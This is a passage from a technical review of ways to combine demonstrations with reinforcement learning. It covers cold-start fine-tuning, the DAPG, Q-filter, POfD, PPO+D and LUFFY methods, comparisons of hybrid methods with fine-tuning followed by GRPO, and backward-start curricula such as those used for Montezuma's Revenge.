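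| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after cold start | R1 after first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese maths olympiad) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |

The cold start made the model much better at following instructions, but it didn't raise the maths scores the model could reach with reinforcement learning. After its first round of reinforcement learning, R1 was still behind R1-Zero on both maths tests. Part of the gap may come from an extra reward for sticking to one language, which slightly lowered performance. The cold start did teach mathematics efficiently, since a few thousand examples took the base model most of the way from 15.6% to R1-Zero's level. However, some of those examples came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

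Most developers still use both stages. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes SFT followed by reinforcement learning as common practice when a reliable reward is available. It describes SFT as essential if the model doesn't know the task or can't produce enough successes. About half of the papers in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), which covers systems that search the web to answer questions, skip this initial SFT stage, called a cold start. WebSailor, one of the systems that uses it, has to make long series of searches with very rare rewards. It ended up performing much better with a cold start than without one.

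The amount of cold-start data varies widely. Yuan and colleagues used dozens of examples, mainly to teach a format, while *Pangu Embedded* (2025) used tens of thousands of long solutions.

### How many demonstrations, and which ones

More demonstrations usually help, but with diminishing returns. In *PIRLNav*, reinforcement learning raised the robot's success rate by about 10 points after it had learned to imitate 20,000 demonstrations, and by 6.3 points after it had learned to imitate 77,000. The final success rate was 66.4% with 35,000 demonstrations and 70.4% with all 77,000, which took people about 2,400 hours to record.

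The source of the demonstrations mattered more. Ramrakhya and colleagues compared human demonstrations with two kinds that a program could generate. One followed the shortest path to the object, and the other explored the house systematically until the object came into view. To make the comparison fair, they chose clones that all succeeded about 48% of the time in the training houses. After reinforcement learning, success rates in new houses were 66.1% with human demonstrations, 51.3% with systematic exploration and 43.6% with shortest paths.

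The shortest paths relied on a map that the robot didn't have. In a new house, the robot can't know where the object is, so it has nothing useful to copy from them. Without reinforcement learning, a policy trained to imitate 240,000 such paths found the object only 6.4% of the time. Human players also had to search for the object, so the robot could learn how to search from their demonstrations. A demonstration is most useful if the policy could have chosen the same actions with the information it has.

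*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive study for language models. The researchers trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using SFT and then GRPO. They varied how many worked maths solutions they used, which ones, and how often they repeated them. In one set of runs with Llama 3, accuracy after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in final accuracy.

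Two passes over half the examples usually beat one pass over all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. Eight passes scored better than two after SFT, but clearly worse after reinforcement learning. In another comparison, Llama 3 scored 5% lower on MATH-500 after SFT on varied examples than after SFT on repeated ones, but 5.9% higher after reinforcement learning.

Scores after training on short solutions were misleading in the same way. Short solutions resemble what the model already writes, so it learns them quickly and its score rises fast. But a model trained on them gains less from reinforcement learning afterwards than one trained on solutions of mixed length.

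Qwen3-4B gave the most discouraging result. All the SFT datasets raised its score substantially, but most left it worse after reinforcement learning than if it had skipped SFT. The exceptions were the longest solutions and a mixture of 10,000 of the longest with 10,000 of the shortest. Kang and colleagues don't establish why this model differs, but its pretraining may already have included plenty of similar solutions.

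An early sign of this appeared in Minecraft. Baker and colleagues also trained a clone on recordings of people building houses. It could already make stone tools, which the clone of early-game videos could not, and its reward rose faster at first. After 800,000 episodes, however, the early-game clone was slightly ahead. The comparison used one run of each clone, so it is weak evidence by itself.

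### Memorization

A model can score well after SFT even though its attempts lack variety. Suppose clone A always solves 40 of 100 problems and never solves the other 60, while clone B solves each of the 100 problems 30% of the time. A scores higher, but GRPO gets no learning signal from it because all eight attempts in each group receive the same reward. For B, 94% of groups contain both successes and failures, so GRPO can learn from them.

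Too many passes over the same demonstrations teach a model to give nearly all its probability to one continuation, which lowers its entropy and leaves it few alternatives to try. The loss on solutions outside the training data then starts to rise, because the model gives very little probability to other valid ways of writing them. Its accuracy can still improve while this happens.

Kang and colleagues therefore tested whether this loss, or pass@64, predicts the final result better than accuracy does. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with accuracy after reinforcement learning, where 1 means the models are in the same order on both.

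| Model and what varied | Accuracy after SFT | Loss on new solutions | pass@64 after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, amount and repetition | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Mistral NeMo, amount and repetition | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3, choice of examples | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Mistral NeMo, choice of examples | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

The loss is unsuitable for comparing models trained on different kinds of examples, because it also depends on how closely the test solutions resemble the training solutions. Pass@64 doesn't depend on this resemblance, but it requires at least 64 attempts per problem. In the example above, pass@64 is 40% for A and almost 100% for B.

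### The half-fitted policy

Too little SFT can also do harm. When Kang and colleagues trained Mistral NeMo on small numbers of short solutions, its score fell below the original model's. The score recovered with more examples, but it took more examples to restore the score after reinforcement learning than the score before it.

A likely reason is that the model has partly lost its old way of writing and hasn't yet learned the new one. Suppose it gets each step of a ten-step solution right 90% of the time if it keeps to one style, but only 50% of the time just after switching. If it switches before each later step with probability one half, it gets each of those steps right 70% of the time on average. Its chance of solving the whole problem is then 0.9 × 0.7⁹, or 3.6%, compared with 35% if it keeps to either style. None of these experiments measured how often a model switched styles, so this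 explanation is a guess.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found a similar threshold. It taught a model separate skills through SFT, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combine them. The model generalized poorly when reinforcement learning started from the checkpoint after 1,000 SFT steps, and far better when it started from the one after 2,000, although the two checkpoints' scores before reinforcement learning differed only moderately. The best results came from starting after about 3,000 steps.

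In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), by contrast, a model trained to navigate app screens did best with the least SFT. After one pass over the demonstrations, it started reinforcement learning with a lower reward than after two to five passes, but it learned faster and finished highest. The two results needn't conflict, because one pass over a large dataset may already be past the threshold. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar disagreements among other studies, so the only safe way to choose a checkpoint is to try reinforcement learning from several.

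### Staying close to the model's own style

The half-fitted policy suggests that demonstrations should resemble what the model would write anyway. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a method called PEAR. It keeps the demonstrations but multiplies each token's loss by the probability that the model would continue as the demonstration does, divided by the probability that the demonstrator would.

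Suppose that after token A, the demonstrator writes B and then C with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while the model would do so with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The weight on A is 0.01/0.72, or about 0.014. The model therefore learns little about writing A, since it would rarely continue with B and C in its own attempts. In practice, PEAR limits how large or small these weights can get.

After SFT and reinforcement learning on logic puzzles, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 38.3% with PEAR and 13.1% with ordinary SFT. The same experiments confirmed that scores after SFT are a poor guide to final results. For this model, the method that scored best after SFT did worst after reinforcement learning. That method trained only on tokens to which the model already gave a fairly high probability. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also found that pass@k didn't always rank the methods correctly,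 so it may be less reliable for comparing training methods than for comparing datasets.

*PriFT* (2026) compared SFT methods in the same way and found a milder version of the pattern. Qwen3-8B started weak after ordinary SFT but improved a lot with reinforcement learning, while it started stronger and improved less after an alternative called DFT. PriFT, which uses the pretrained model's probabilities to guide SFT, finished about 5 points ahead of both after reinforcement learning.

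These results seem to contradict Kang and colleagues' finding about short solutions, which were also close to the model's own writing but prepared it badly for reinforcement learning. The difference may be that choosing the shortest solutions removes the difficult reasoning from the training data, while PEAR keeps it and only changes how much each token counts. A token's weight in PEAR depends on what comes after it, so an unlikely but crucial step can keep its full weight if the model is likely to continue the same way from there. But the tokens leading up to that step lose weight, and on a problem the model has never solved, those may be the ones it most needs to learn.

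## Using demonstrations inside the policy update

The two-stage recipe stops using demonstrations once reinforcement learning starts, and later updates can erase what the policy learned from them. An alternative is to include some demonstrations in every policy update. PPO and GRPO don't allow this directly, because both assume that the current policy, or a very recent version of it, produced the data.

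### The importance ratio of a demonstrated action

Both algorithms use the ratio ρ = π(a | s)/μ(a | s), where μ is the policy that produced the data. For the policy's own fresh attempts, ρ is close to 1. Now suppose a written solution contains a token to which the model gives probability 0.001, while the solution's author would have chosen it with probability 0.8. The ratio is then 0.00125. The gradient of PPO's objective for this token is

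∇(ρA) = ρA ∇log π(a | s)

so with an advantage of 1, the update is 800 times weaker than in SFT. If the critic gives the token a negative advantage, the ratio is already below the lower clipping limit of 0.8, and clipping removes the update altogether.

Usually nobody knows μ anyway. A person's solution comes without probabilities, and another language model may split the text into different tokens. An engineer could pretend that the model being trained wrote the solution and use that model's own probability as μ. The ratio then starts at 1, but because of clipping, raising a probability from 0.001 to 0.5 takes at least 35 batches that contain the demonstration.

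Better estimates of μ would not solve the problem. Suppose μ always produces the same demonstration τ*. The exact correction weights it by π(τ*), so its gradient is π(τ*) ∇log π(τ*), which is one term of the earlier sum for ∇p. The correct weight is therefore the same tiny factor that made the gradient vanish before. To learn quickly from a demonstration, a method has to give it more weight, which means no longer following the gradient of the success probability alone.

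### An imitation term that decays

The simplest way to do this is to leave out the ratio and add the gradient of behaviour cloning to the policy gradient. Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, call their version DAPG. It first clones the demonstrations and then follows

g = Σ A(s, a) ∇log π(a | s) + λ₀λ₁ᵏ A_max Σ ∇log π(a | s)

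The first sum is over the policy's own actions and the second is over demonstrated ones. A_max is the largest advantage among the policy's own actions in the current batch, and k counts the iterations. With λ₀ = 0.1 and λ₁ = 0.95, a demonstrated action starts with 10% of the weight of the policy's best action. That share falls to 0.8% after 50 iterations and 0.06% after 100.

Ideally, the weight on each demonstrated action would be that action's own advantage, but estimating it takes extra attempts. Rajeswaran and colleagues use A_max instead because, early in training, the demonstrator's actions are probably at least as good as the policy's. They let the weight decay because this stops being true as the policy improves.

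If every attempt fails and the critic predicts zero everywhere, A_max is zero, so the imitation term disappears too. In practice the critic always has some error, and DAPG rescales each update to a fixed size, so the imitation term still has an effect. Adding the same term to PPO without this rescaling would probably work less well on a task with no successes.

The experiments used a simulated 24-joint robot hand and 25 demonstrations per task. People recorded most of the demonstrations in virtual reality. The table gives the hours of simulated robot time needed to reach 90% success.

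| Task | DAPG, pass-or-fail reward | From scratch, hand-designed dense reward | From scratch, pass-or-fail reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a ball to a target | 5.8 | 98 | Never |
| Hammer in a nail | 6.1 | 50 | Never |
| Open a door | 4.7 | 16.2 | Never |
| Turn a pen in the hand | 3.3 | 96 | 322 |

The cloned policies usually failed on their own. On the hammer task, for example, the clone could often pick up the hammer but rarely swung it near the nail. Rajeswaran and colleagues argue that the demonstrations of the swing become useful only after the policy can pick up the hammer reliably, so they keep the demonstrations in training. The table doesn't include cloning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, so it isn't a direct test of this argument.

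*Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later used the same method on physical robot hands. Policies learned this way still depend on the situations used in training. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corrective Demonstrations and a Low-Cost Sensor* (2022), a DAPG policy trained on a 30 cm wide strip of table moved the ball successfully more than 95% of the time on that strip, but only 69% of the time on a 50 cm wide strip.

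### Copying only the better actions

A fixed schedule can't tell which demonstrated actions the policy has already improved on. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, use the critic to decide. Their algorithm, DDPG, has a policy that outputs a single action π(s) and a critic Q(s, a) that predicts the reward to come after any action a. The critic can learn from anybody's actions, so DDPG doesn't need an importance ratio. The imitation loss is

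L = Σ ‖π(s) − a‖² · 1[Q(s, a) > Q(s, π(s))]

where a is the demonstrated action and the last factor, the Q-filter, is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the critic gives the demonstrated action 0.7 and the policy's action 0.5, the policy moves towards the demonstration. Once the policy finds an action worth 0.8, the loss in that situation disappears. Each update uses 1,024 of the policy's own steps and 128 demonstrated ones.

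Nair and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to stack blocks into a tower. They recorded 100 demonstrations in virtual reality. Stacking N blocks takes N − 1 moves, because the first block is already in place, and the arm has 50 actions for each move. The sparse reward is 1 only if all the blocks are in place, while the step reward gives a point for each block in place.

The baselines were cloning alone, DDPG alone, and cloning followed by DDPG. All the versions with DDPG also used hindsight relabelling, which treats the outcome of a failed attempt as if it had been the goal. The last column adds attempts that start from situations in the demonstrations.

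| Blocks and reward | Cloning | DDPG | Cloning, then DDPG | DDPG with filtered imitation | The same, with demonstration starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, sparse | 65% | 0% | 65% | 99% | 97% |
| 3, sparse | 1% | 0% | 1% | 99% | 89% |
| 4, sparse | – | – | – | 1% | 54% |
| 4, step | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91% | 73% |
| 5, step | – | – | – | 49% | 50% |
| 6, step | – | – | – | 4% | 32% |

With three blocks, cloning and reinforcement learning failed both separately and in sequence, but the combined update succeeded 99% of the time. The two-stage method failed because the untrained critic ruined the cloned policy almost immediately. Training the critic first on stored data didn't help, so the failure partly reflects a weakness in DDPG's critic rather than in two-stage training generally. The results for taller towers are less certain because Nair and colleagues ran only two seeds for four and five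 blocks and one for six.

They then removed the imitation loss but left the demonstrations in the data that DDPG trains on. Learning to stack three blocks took about twice as long, and the policy never succeeded at the longer tasks. With the step reward for four blocks and no imitation loss to push it to continue, the policy placed one block and stopped, probably because another move risked knocking over the tower and losing the point it already had.

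Removing only the Q-filter slowed learning to stack three blocks but gave mixed results on taller towers. The filter's accuracy depends on the critic, which is least reliable early in training. The filter also can't be added directly to PPO, whose critic estimates the value of states rather than actions, or to GRPO, which has no critic.

### Rewarding demonstrator-like behaviour

Another way to avoid the importance ratio is to put the demonstrations into the reward. Kang, Jie and Feng (2018), in *Policy Optimization with Demonstrations*, call this method POfD. It compares how often the policy and the demonstrator reach each situation and take each action there. If these distributions are d_π and d_E, the policy maximises

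J(θ) − λ JS(d_π, d_E)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are.

To estimate the divergence, POfD trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the policy's steps from the demonstrator's. Its output D(s, a) is the estimated probability that a step came from the policy. The reward for each step becomes

r′ = r − λ log D(s, a)

With λ = 0.1, a step earns a bonus of 0.01 if the discriminator is 90% confident that it came from the policy, and 0.23 if it is 90% confident that it came from the demonstrator. The policy still trains only on its own attempts, so the data stay on-policy and PPO works unchanged. The bonus gives the policy something to learn from even if every attempt fails. But the policy has to reach a demonstrated situation by itself before it can earn the bonus there, so it learns from the demonstrations less directly than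 it would with an imitation loss.

For most of their tests, Kang, Jie and Feng used one poor demonstration from a partly trained agent. In one task, a simulated two-legged walker earned 1 point for each unit it moved forward. The table shows final scores for this task and two others of the same kind, measured with the simulator's original dense reward. The third column shows scores for TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, trained on the dense reward.

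| Task | Demonstration | TRPO with dense reward | POfD with sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 794 | 3,571 | 3,652 |
| Walker | 1,701 | 6,717 | 7,687 |
| Humanoid | 2,800 | 9,575 | 9,823 |

TRPO with the sparse reward made little progress on any of these. Two other methods that used the demonstration, GAIL and DDPGfD, scored close to it on the hopper and walker and below it on the humanoid. GAIL trains only on the discriminator's reward, not the task's, so nothing in its objective rewards doing better than the demonstrator.

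These tasks are easier than a pass-or-fail task because the walking robot earns its first point after a short distance. They also suit the bonus because −log D is always positive, so every extra step adds to the reward and encourages the robot to stay upright. On a task that the policy should finish quickly, the same bonus could encourage it to delay.

### Replaying one demonstration in PPO

Libardi, Dittert and De Fabritiis (2021), in *Guided Exploration with Proximal Policy Optimization using a Single Demonstration*, put demonstrations into PPO's own update. They treat a demonstration as an attempt in which the agent happened to choose the right action every time. The demonstrator's policy gives that action probability 1, so the ratio is simply π(a | s), and the objective becomes

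min(π(a | s) A, clip(π(a | s), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

Tiny ratios are less of a problem here because the agent has only nine actions. An untrained policy gives each a probability of about 0.11, so the ratio is much larger than for an unlikely token in a vocabulary of many thousands.

The method, PPO+D, chooses what to train on at the end of each episode. At first, it replays a successful trajectory 10% of the time and a promising failure 30% of the time, and otherwise lets the agent make a new attempt. The only successful trajectory at the start is the human demonstration. A failure is promising if the critic predicted a high value at some point, for example because the agent came close to a situation in the demonstration. PPO+D stores each new success alongside the demonstration, which leaves room for one fewer failure. After 50 successes, it replays successes 40% of the time and no longer replays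 failures.

The test tasks came from Animal-AI, a simulated 3D arena that the agent sees only from its own viewpoint. The agent had to push one or two boxes into a gap, climb a ramp and cross to the reward, with no reward for the earlier steps. Its starting position changed in every episode, so repeating the recorded actions would not work.

| Method | Human demonstrations | Result |
|---|---|---|
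| PPO | 0 | Never succeeded, even on the easiest task |
| Cloning | 10 or 100 | Occasional successes |
| GAIL | 100 | Never succeeded |
| PPO with a cloning loss | 1 | Occasional successes |
| PPO+D | 1 | Learned all four tasks to some degree |

PPO+D took between 5 million and 500 million frames, depending on the task. It worked from new starting positions, but in the two tasks where the arrangement of boxes also varied, it failed on arrangements that the demonstration didn't show. Libardi and colleagues suggest that the agent first learns to succeed from starting positions close to the demonstrated one, then from positions farther away. The agent can't progress gradually in this way from one arrangement of boxes to another.

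The agent also departed from the demonstration. In one two-box task, it learned to "surf" on a single box without moving the other. Libardi and colleagues added a wall to the hardest task to block this trick.

Replaying promising failures was essential in the two-box task where Libardi and colleagues tested it. In an easy one-box task, leaving them out sometimes made learning faster, but some runs failed completely. In a separate test without replayed failures, replaying successes 30% of the time worked better than 10%, 50% or 70%. Libardi and colleagues suspect that the agent forgets the demonstration if replay is too rare, and learns too little from its own mistakes if replay is too frequent. On the game Breakout, which gives frequent rewards, PPO+D learned more slowly than ordinary PPO.

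### A demonstration in a GRPO group

With GRPO, the natural place for a demonstration is the group. LUFFY, a method introduced in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), combines seven attempts by the model with one correct solution written by DeepSeek-R1 in each group. Each solution's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of all eight.

If all seven of the model's attempts fail, the average reward is 1/8. The demonstration then gets an advantage of +7/8 and each failure gets −1/8, whereas ordinary GRPO would give every attempt an advantage of zero. If k of the model's attempts succeed, the demonstration's advantage is (7 − k)/8, which falls to zero when all seven succeed.

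The update now makes the model's failed attempts less likely, although the demonstration doesn't show what was wrong with them. This effect cancels on average because the demonstration raises the baseline by 1/8 whatever the model writes, but in any one batch, correct steps in a failed solution become less likely along with the mistakes. In an all-fail group, the model therefore learns from the demonstration's advantage of +7/8, and how much it learns depends on the importance ratio.

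### Reweighting unlikely tokens

Yan and colleagues don't know DeepSeek-R1's token probabilities, so they set μ = 1, as in PPO+D. The ratio is then the model's own probability π, and a token's update is πA ∇log π. The update is largest for tokens the model already gives high probability and close to zero for those it gives low probability. Training with this weight quickly narrowed the model's choices, because it strengthened the familiar parts of the demonstrations and had little effect on the rest.

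LUFFY therefore replaces the ratio with f(π) = π/(π + γ), where γ = 0.1. The weight on ∇log π changes from π to

γπ/(π + γ)²

A later method, *MOER* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026), instead uses the weight π/max(π, 0.1), which comes from an earlier method called TRAPO. The table compares these weights for an advantage of 1.

| Token's probability | SFT | Plain ratio | LUFFY | MOER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
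| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 1 |

LUFFY gives an unlikely token up to ten times the weight that the plain ratio does, but still far less than SFT does. A token with probability 0.001 gets about 1% of its SFT weight, and one with probability one in a million gets 0.001%. Zhong and colleagues describe all these objectives as softened forms of SFT. The softening protects the model from abrupt changes, but it also slows learning on the steps the model is least likely to find by itself.

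Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 45.5 on six maths benchmarks when trained with ordinary GRPO. Adding a demonstration to the group while keeping the plain ratio lowered the average to 44.4. The new weight raised it to 47.8, and removing clipping from the model's own attempts raised it further to 50.1. Zhong and colleagues later put the clipping back because training became unstable without it in the later stages.

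The most relevant test for the zero-success regime used Llama-3.1-8B, which is much weaker at mathematics. Yan and colleagues trained it on 25,400 problems that DeepSeek-R1 could solve in at most 4,000 tokens. The training reward collapsed to zero with ordinary GRPO but rose steadily with LUFFY. Both methods learned on an easier set, limited to solutions of at most 2,000 tokens.

### Hybrids compared with SFT followed by GRPO

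Several later methods also combine SFT and reinforcement learning in a single stage. SRFT adds both losses in every batch and uses entropy to set their weights. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes ReLIFT as collecting hard problems during reinforcement learning and inserting an SFT update once it has enough demonstrations for them. HPT, from *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), uses SFT on a problem if all the model's attempts fail and GRPO otherwise. All these papers reported better results than SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

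Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that many of these comparisons were unfair. To save memory, SFT software splits a batch into smaller pieces and adds up their gradients. A bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, passed only the first piece's gradient to the optimizer when the optimizer ran on the CPU. Another bug gave the wrong weights to solutions of different lengths. Fixing both raised an SFT model's average score from 48.3 to 54.0. The hybrids ran on other software, so the main bug lowered only the scores of the baselines they were compared with. SRFT's SFT baseline was weak for a different reason, a learning rate ten times lower.

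The first column of the table shows Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six maths benchmarks, and the second shows Llama-3.1-8B's average score on five of them.

| Method | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 14.4 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 16.2 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 21.5 |
| SFT alone, corrected | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| SFT followed by GRPO, corrected | 57.0 | 43.7 |

When Limozin and colleagues reran LUFFY on Qwen, it scored 46.3 rather than 50.1. A shorter version of the two-stage method, with 50 steps of GRPO instead of 500, scored 55.6 and used about half as much computation as LUFFY. On three tests outside mathematics, SRFT scored 62.5 and the full two-stage method scored 59.9.

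The gap is largest for Llama, the model that most needed the demonstrations. After SFT, Llama started GRPO earning a reward on about 60% of its attempts. With LUFFY, its reward started near zero and stayed low for 500 steps. Limozin and colleagues argue that the model's own failures dilute the demonstrations. The weights in the previous table suggest another reason, since LUFFY gives very little weight to tokens that are unlikely under Llama. LUFFY also trains on only 64,000 demonstrations in 500 steps, or about 1.4 passes through the data, while SFT in these comparisons usually makes three passes at full weight.

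This is consistent with the finding that LUFFY learned where GRPO alone collapsed. Including a demonstration in the group worked much better than having none, but ordinary imitation beforehand worked better still. The evidence covers only two models and one subject, and none of these comparisons included a hybrid applied to a model that had already had proper SFT.

Later results also favour two stages. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) changed SFT to keep the model's choices more varied, which raised its score after GRPO from 53.7% to 58.7%, above LUFFY and two other hybrids. MOER lets the model finish partial demonstrations and replaces failed completions with the full demonstration. It averaged 49.1 on the six benchmarks with the same Qwen model and training problems as in the table. This was the best result among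 the hybrids tested in its paper but well below 57.0, though differences in evaluation may explain part of the gap. Qu and colleagues and *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) also report that training on off-policy solutions can be unstable.

### Imperfect demonstrations and when to stop imitating

A permanent imitation term holds the policy back once it is better than the demonstrator. If the term disappears too early, the policy may lose skills it hasn't used yet. DAPG's schedule suited its tasks, which took 30 to 55 iterations to learn. By then the imitation weight had decayed to between 21% and 6% of its starting value. On a task that took 500 iterations, the same schedule would remove nearly all imitation long before the policy reached the later steps. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that the exact settings mattered little, but that finding covers only these four tasks.

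Methods that respond to the policy's progress avoid this. The Q-filter can stop imitation of the first grasp while continuing it for the last block. LUFFY adjusts imitation for each problem, and HPT uses SFT on a problem only when every attempt in the group fails. Under HPT's rule, SFT declines gradually as the model improves. If the model succeeds 5% of the time and makes eight attempts per visit to a problem, it still gets SFT on about two thirds of visits, because all eight attempts fail.

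These methods also differ in how they handle bad demonstrations. DAPG's imitation term weights every demonstrated action equally, so the policy copies mistakes until the term decays. The Q-filter can reject a mistake once the critic rates the policy's own action higher. When a robot arm had to slide a puck to a target, only 7 of Nair and colleagues' 100 demonstrations succeeded, yet their method learned about twice as fast as reinforcement learning without demonstrations. Hindsight relabelling helped by giving the failed demonstrations a reward. POfD's guarantee of faster improvement assumes only that the demonstrator is better than the policy early in training, which even a poor demonstrator can be.

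For language models, a checker can remove demonstrations with wrong answers, as Yan and colleagues did before training, but it can't detect correct solutions that are needlessly long or depend on a lucky guess. LUFFY gives these solutions the same advantage as the model's own correct attempts, so it keeps training the model to imitate them until the model solves the problem every time.

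## Starting episodes partway through a demonstration

All of these methods train the policy to act like the demonstrator. But a demonstration also records a series of situations that lead to success, and these are useful even if the policy never copies the demonstrator's actions. Even a poor policy has a fair chance of succeeding if it starts a few steps before the end of a successful trajectory. Once it has learned the ending, new attempts can start a little earlier in the trajectory.

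### The backward method

Salimans and Chen used this idea to train a policy on Montezuma's Revenge. They needed one demonstration and an emulator that could restore any saved moment of the game. If the demonstration ended at the first key, the first episodes would start with the character in front of it, where a single jump earns the reward. Later episodes would start halfway up the ladder, then just before the skull, then on the rope, and finally at the beginning of the game.

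In the training run, 1,024 copies of the game ran in parallel. Each copy started from a random moment just before the current reset point, and PPO trained the policy on the resulting attempts. An attempt counted as a success if it scored at least as much as the demonstrator did from the same moment on. Whenever at least 20% of attempts succeeded, the reset point moved back by a fixed number of steps. Training ended when the reset point reached the beginning of the demonstration.

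The policy never imitates the demonstrator's actions. Its network has a memory of recent frames, so the program replays a short stretch of the demonstration to fill that memory before the policy takes over, but leaves those steps out of the gradient. Because all the training data come from the policy itself, the importance ratios that cause trouble for replayed demonstrations stay close to 1.

A success rate at the 20% threshold gives the policy plenty to learn from. In GRPO, for comparison, 83% of groups of eight attempts would contain both successes and failures at that rate. The policy also keeps practising the later part of the game, because attempts from earlier starting points have to pass through it.

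The demonstration doesn't have to come from a person. Go-Explore, for example, finds trajectories by search and uses the backward method in its second phase.

### The blind cliff walk

A toy problem shows how much this can save. An agent walks along a cliff with N positions and has two actions at each. One action takes it to the next position and the other makes it fall, which ends the attempt. The only reward is at the far end. Knowing the right action at one position doesn't help the agent predict the right action at any other.

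With N = 20, an untrained agent that starts at the beginning succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about once in a million attempts. Failed attempts usually last only a step or two, so the total number of steps before the first reward is also on the order of 2ᴺ.

With backward starts, the agent first starts one step from the end, where it finds the right action in half of its attempts. Then it starts two steps from the end. It has already learned the last action, so its chance of success is again about 1/2 rather than 1/4. At each stage, the agent has only one new action to learn, because it already knows the steps that follow. There are N stages, and an attempt takes at most N steps, so the total is on the order of N² steps. For N = 20, that is about 400 steps instead of a million.

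These figures leave out constant factors, since a policy gradient method needs more than one success to learn an action. Salimans and Chen measured how many steps such a method took to solve the problem with 95% probability. The number grew quadratically with problem size under backward starts and exponentially under ordinary ones.

The calculation also assumes that the agent keeps what it has learned. If it took each of the last 19 actions correctly only 95% of the time, it would get all 19 right in 38% of attempts, and its success rate at the start of the final stage would be 19%.

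Moving the start back too far at once makes the required training grow exponentially again. Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues (2018) developed the same method independently in *Backplay* and proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the training a stage requires grows exponentially with its length. The table applies this result to the 20-step cliff, assuming that the agent masters each stage after one success.

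| Positions added per stage | Stages | Attempts per stage | Attempts in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 80 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 20 (ordinary start) | 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

### The result on Montezuma's Revenge

Salimans and Chen recorded a demonstration that scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes of play, using a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes. The trained policy scored 74,500 in about 12 minutes, while the best earlier published result they list was 41,098. The policy collected more diamonds than Salimans and Chen had, and it used a key that they hadn't known would reappear after a while.

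The run used 128 GPUs for two weeks, or about 43,000 GPU-hours. This was too much compute for Salimans and Chen to repeat, so the experiment doesn't show how reliably the method works. The policy also trained on the game's score, which includes many rewards along the way, so the experiment didn't test the method on a 15-minute task with a single reward at the end.

The policy was also fragile. The game is deterministic, and the policy chose its actions with little randomness, so it could follow nearly the same route every time. When Salimans and Chen made the actions "sticky", so that the game repeated the previous action with probability 25% at every frame, the average score fell to about 10,000. That is not much more than the 8,152 PPO reached with a novelty bonus and no demonstration. Replacing 1% of the policy's actions with random ones lowered the score to 8,400. Human players also do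 worse with such disturbances, but Salimans and Chen had the impression that their scores fall less.

"Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration" reports finding no settings that got the policy through the whole demonstration on the Atari games Pitfall! and Gravitar. One difficulty is that the policy can't return exactly to the recorded situations, because it chooses actions at a different rate from the human player and with some randomness. It therefore has to recognize situations that are similar but not identical. This may be harder in games where small details matter, and larger networks helped somewhat.

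Even on Montezuma's Revenge, they had to tune the entropy bonus carefully to leave room for exploration without ruining a long game.

### When to move the start

*Backplay* moves the starting point back on a schedule fixed in advance. In its maze experiments, for example, episodes started fewer than 4 steps from the goal for the first 350 rounds of training, then 4 to 8 steps away, then 8 to 16, and so on. From round 1,750 on, they always started at the usual starting point.

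Resnick and colleagues compared this schedule with starting each episode at a random moment from the whole demonstration. On 100 mazes with shortest-path demonstrations, PPO learned nothing useful from ordinary starts. It found routes within five steps of the shortest in all the mazes with the schedule and in 91% with random moments. The schedule mainly saved time, reaching a high success rate by about round 1,800 rather than about 3,000.

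The order mattered much more in Pommerman, a game of up to 800 turns in which four players try to blow each other up. With a reward only for winning, the policy learned little when episodes started at the beginning of the game or at random points in the demonstration. On about half of the 100 training maps, the policy trained with the schedule won at least 80% of its games against three copies of its demonstrator.

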